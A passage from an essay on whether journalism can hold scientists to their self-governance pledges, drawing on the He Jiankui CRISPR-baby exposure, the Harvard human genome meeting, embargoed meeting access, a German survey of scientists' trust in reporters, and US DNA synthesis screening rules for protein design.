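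An embargo would not have satisfied the critics. Speaking for the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, Marcy Darnovsky called the semi-secret meeting "a new low in scientific accountability" in the group's *Behind Closed Doors*. But the group had also criticized a summit on human gene editing the previous December, which the press had covered widely, because too few kinds of people had taken part. Endy and Zoloth likewise wanted theologians, philosophers and longtime critics of synthetic biology to help frame the question from the beginning. After the organizers published their plan, the two told reporters by email that they were still waiting for "a serious public debate," according to BioEd Online's *Plan to synthesize human genome elicits mixed response*.

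Watching is not the same as taking part. Reporters in the room could have described the argument, but they could not have put a theologian on a panel. The press can, however, tell excluded people that a decision is coming while they still have time to object. Endy's post gave them one day to do so, whereas the 1975 embargo left them no time.

Scientists also have reason to be wary because a public outcry can lead to clumsy restrictions. Endy and Zoloth write that after researchers built a polio virus from scratch in 2002, policymakers could not imagine how anyone would control such a technology and cancelled public funding for research on DNA synthesis. This held back work in unrelated fields. They blame the choice of such a controversial project, and they still wanted an open discussion of the human genome plan. Keeping quiet would have been a poor remedy anyway, since policymakers who learn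 of an experiment late have even less time to think about it. In Cambridge, the mayor proposed a two-year ban, but the city adopted moderate rules instead because the council let a citizens' board spend months studying the subject.

The Harvard meeting is a fair test of what happens when organizers exclude reporters, but the guests made no pledge, so it provides no evidence on whether press scrutiny makes scientists keep their pledges.

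### The exposure of He Jiankui

The best evidence on this question comes from gene-edited babies. When Chinese researchers edited the genes of a human embryo in a dish in 2015, scientists pleaded with their colleagues not to make a baby with the technique. The United States and much of Europe did not allow it, but other countries could set their own rules. *The untold story of the circle of trust* (Cohen, 2019) describes an expert committee that preferred national regulation and "voluntary self-regulation pursuant to professional guidelines" to an international ban.

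He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead and recruited couples in which the man had HIV. He used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable a gene called CCR5 in their embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to the virus. The Chinese government's 2003 guidance to fertility clinics prohibited such pregnancies, though it may not have had the force of law. One of the women gave birth to twin girls in October 2018.

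Antonio Regalado, a reporter for *MIT Technology Review*, had heard rumors about the laboratory on a trip to China. According to Quartz's *The Crispr baby news was carefully orchestrated PR*, a Google search for He Jiankui's name and "CCR5" led him to the evidence, an entry in a Chinese registry of clinical trials. On Sunday, November 25, he called the scientist, who declined to comment, and published his story the same day. The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2019), an annotated copy of the article, shows how carefully he limited his claims. He linked to the documents, had an outside gene-editing specialist read them, and wrote that he did not know whether any of the pregnancies had led to a birth.

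Regalado needed a public document rather than access to a meeting, and that document existed only because *Nature* required authors to register a clinical trial before submitting a paper on it. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019), He Jiankui posted his entry on November 8, after the twins' birth, so that he could submit his manuscript. He was trying to follow scientific etiquette, but the entry revealed his work to Regalado.

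The Associated Press (AP) had far better access. He Jiankui had given it his manuscripts and let its photographers into the laboratory. AP reporters showed copies, in strict confidence, to at least three senior American researchers. One of them, Kiran Musunuru of the University of Pennsylvania, saw signs that the editing had gone wrong, and spent Thanksgiving unable to tell his family what was bothering him. The AP explains in *Global exclusive on one of the most important and controversial claims* that it published on the Sunday night because it knew the story was unlikely to stay exclusive.

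The confidentiality allowed experts to examine the data before millions of people read about the claim. But it also gave partial control over the timing to a scientist who had hired an American public relations adviser and commissioned an opinion poll. The reporter who forced the news out had promised him nothing. Offering journalists early access to a pledge involves the same tradeoff, since the reporters who accept will understand more, but someone outside the agreement may have to publish first.

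The exposure had serious consequences for He Jiankui. By the next day, his university had distanced itself from him and *Nature* had stopped reviewing his paper. Feng Zhang of MIT, whom He Jiankui regarded as the true inventor of CRISPR, called for a moratorium on gene-edited babies. In December 2019, CBS News reported that He Jiankui had been sentenced to three years in prison, according to the source list for the Science History Institute's *Distillations* podcast.

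But exposure came too late to protect the twins. It may have discouraged other scientists from trying the same thing, though nobody can know how many experiments it prevented. Cohen writes that people in the field had to accept that both regulation and their own efforts to control CRISPR had failed.

Colleagues could have acted sooner. Rudolf Jaenisch, an MIT biologist, heard about the plan before the pregnancies began and told He Jiankui that the idea "was nuts." He Jiankui told him nothing more about it. *Nature* later asked in an editorial who could have prevented the experiment by raising the alarm. The eighth commitment in the protein design pledge is meant for people in Jaenisch's position. It might help some of them speak up, but it could also lead a determined colleague to confide in nobody. He Jiankui now plays the villain in a grand story of heroic science, as Hurlbut (2021) observes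 in *Decoding the CRISPR-baby stories*, and that role is convenient for everyone who knew and kept quiet.

The case supports the idea that exposure can punish a breach if a reporter can find a record of it. The protein designers promised to communicate the risks of their work, but they did not promise to list risky projects in a public registry before starting them. In 2019, a World Health Organization panel proposed such a registry for gene-editing experiments and wanted journals to refuse papers from unregistered projects. A similar rule for the riskiest protein design work would probably help reporters more than a seat at the next summit.

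### What if the discussion itself is dangerous?

The protein designers reasonably want secure meetings, because a detailed account of a weakness in DNA screening could help an attacker. Many people who favor openness would agree that such details should stay private.

One compromise would be to admit reporters under an embargo but close the technical sessions. Reporters would hear the participants argue over principles, release policies and who ought to decide. They would leave when someone began describing a specific weakness. Afterwards, the organizers would tell them the general subject, who had been in the room and what the group had decided. The embargo on the open sessions could be short, ideally short enough for readers to learn of any proposed commitments before the vote.

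Giving reporters access under an embargo would have improved on the Seattle summit, which seems to have left no independent account of who disagreed with whom. It would also give reporters enough background to ask better questions a year later. One weakness is that an embargo suits information that becomes harmless on a certain date, such as a flaw that companies are about to fix. A method for making a toxin may be as dangerous in ten years as it is today, so closing the session is the real protection for that kind of detail.

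Reporters shut out of a meeting would also have no way of knowing why it was closed. The Harvard organizers closed theirs because of a journal's embargo, then told their guests that privacy would let them speak "freely and candidly" without fear of being misquoted. Both reasons may have been sincere. But a group that closes a session to protect the public can easily come to enjoy the privacy and start holding its awkward arguments in private too.

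An official with no stake in the research could sit in on the closed sessions and confirm that they dealt only with hazardous details. The pledge suggests inviting regulators to its review meetings. Readers would then have to rely on the official's word, which is better than relying on the organizers alone. But nobody at these meetings would be checking what the participants did after they went home.

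### Which conditions of 1975 are missing?

Asilomar was easy to report because it had a date, a place and a vote. The protein designers worked out their promises over several months after the Seattle summit, and people connected with the pledge have since met in Washington, Copenhagen and elsewhere. An editor can much more easily justify sending a reporter to a conference that will settle a question by Thursday noon than to a series of workshops that may never settle anything.

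Reporters also need time, and in 1975 seven American daily newspapers each spared one for most of a week. Matthew Cobb, who attended the 2025 anniversary meeting, named five outlets whose journalists were there, and the only American daily among them was the *New York Times*. His list may be incomplete, but it fits the 2024 launch, when one *Times* story supplied the text for outlets in several countries. A few large publications still have the expertise, but a second or third newspaper with a specialist who could check the first one's account seems scarcer.

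Scientists may also be less willing to help. For *Trust undone*, Marcinkowski, de Haas and Kohler (2026) surveyed 4,089 scientists at German universities and research institutions in the spring of 2023. Each scientist imagined a call from one type of news outlet and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the journalist would treat their expertise properly. They were least confident that journalists would choose the scientific facts that mattered, with an average rating of 2.3 overall and 2.5 for national newspapers, the most trusted type. Their willingness to talk to the news media at all averaged 2.9, just below the middle of the scale.

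Scientists who disliked the coverage of COVID-19 trusted journalists less, and those with less trust were less willing to talk to them. The links are modest, with trust explaining about 8 percent of the variation in willingness. Only 9 percent of the scientists who received the survey completed it, and it covered one country at one time, so it cannot show that trust has fallen since 1975. Trust was low in an older American survey. In 1998, according to Marcinkowski and colleagues, *Science* reported that only 11 percent of scientists had high trust in the press and 22 percent had none.

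The German survey also measured whether journalists give scientists what scientists want, and earlier studies found that many scientists want to review a story before publication. A reporter checking a pledge cannot agree to that, so her sources may rate her poorly because she is doing her job well. But she still needs some of them to talk to her, and a field is difficult to investigate when most people in it would rather not talk.

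The most important missing condition is a local building. Harvard's plan to convert two rooms gave Cambridge something to forbid and gave local reporters a reason to explain the risk to people who lived nearby. A protein designer can release software from an office that needs no special permit, and someone on another continent can use it the next day. A city can still regulate the laboratory where someone makes the protein, as Cambridge does. But the decision to release the design software isn't tied to a particular neighborhood, so nobody can bring it before a council as a local hazard.

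### What only public bodies and auditors can do

Buying DNA remains the easiest physical step to control, and here the US government has gone well beyond the scientists' promise. Days after the Seattle summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for better screening. It led to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which was meant to "encourage" DNA suppliers to screen. The framework appeared about seven weeks after the protein designers published their pledge, but it can't be credited to the pledge because the order came first.

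On November 5, 2026, the Trump administration replaced the framework with a stricter policy, fifteen months late. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, two biosecurity specialists explain the new rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the suppliers with mock attacks. Researchers can lose federal funding for up to five years over a breach, which can also count against their whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

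A newspaper could do almost none of this. A reporter can ask a scientist where she buys her DNA and print the answer, but cannot demand eight years of records or take away a grant. Reporters faced the same limit with the twins. A year after Regalado's story, Dana Carroll, a gene-editing scientist at the University of Utah, complained that nobody had taken a drop of blood to confirm that the girls carried the edit. The test would have been simple, but only the Chinese authorities could arrange it, and state censors were removing news stories about what had happened to the twins.

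Like the early NIH rules, the new policy depends on federal grants, so it does not bind privately funded laboratories. Cambridge adopted rules in 1977 that covered such laboratories in the city, and two bills in Congress could do the same nationwide. In June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among 69 people who asked Congress to make screening mandatory, according to a newsletter from NSCEB (2026), a congressional commission on biotechnology.

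Voters also have more control over a government rule than over a pledge. They can replace the president who issued the rule or the members of Congress who failed to extend it, but nobody outside the field can vote out a pledge's signatories. This gives the rule a stronger claim to legitimacy, though an imperfect one, since few voters will ever choose a candidate because of DNA screening. Public bodies also need scrutiny. About three months before the new policy came out, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) listed regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency that oversees it, among the challenges for DNA screening policy in general. Reporters could investigate, for example, whether an auditor had grown too close to DNA suppliers.

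The government has been much more hesitant to restrict the software. In July 2026, it stopped federal funding for certain high-risk biological experiments, but for AI it mainly promised that officials from several agencies would monitor developments, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that the policy does not prohibit developing software that could design new biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern," such as certain foreign countries. The people who build a protein design model therefore still largely decide when to release it. If one of them skipped the safety evaluation promised in the pledge, no inspection would be scheduled, and the public would probably find out only if a colleague disclosed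 it or a reporter found a document.
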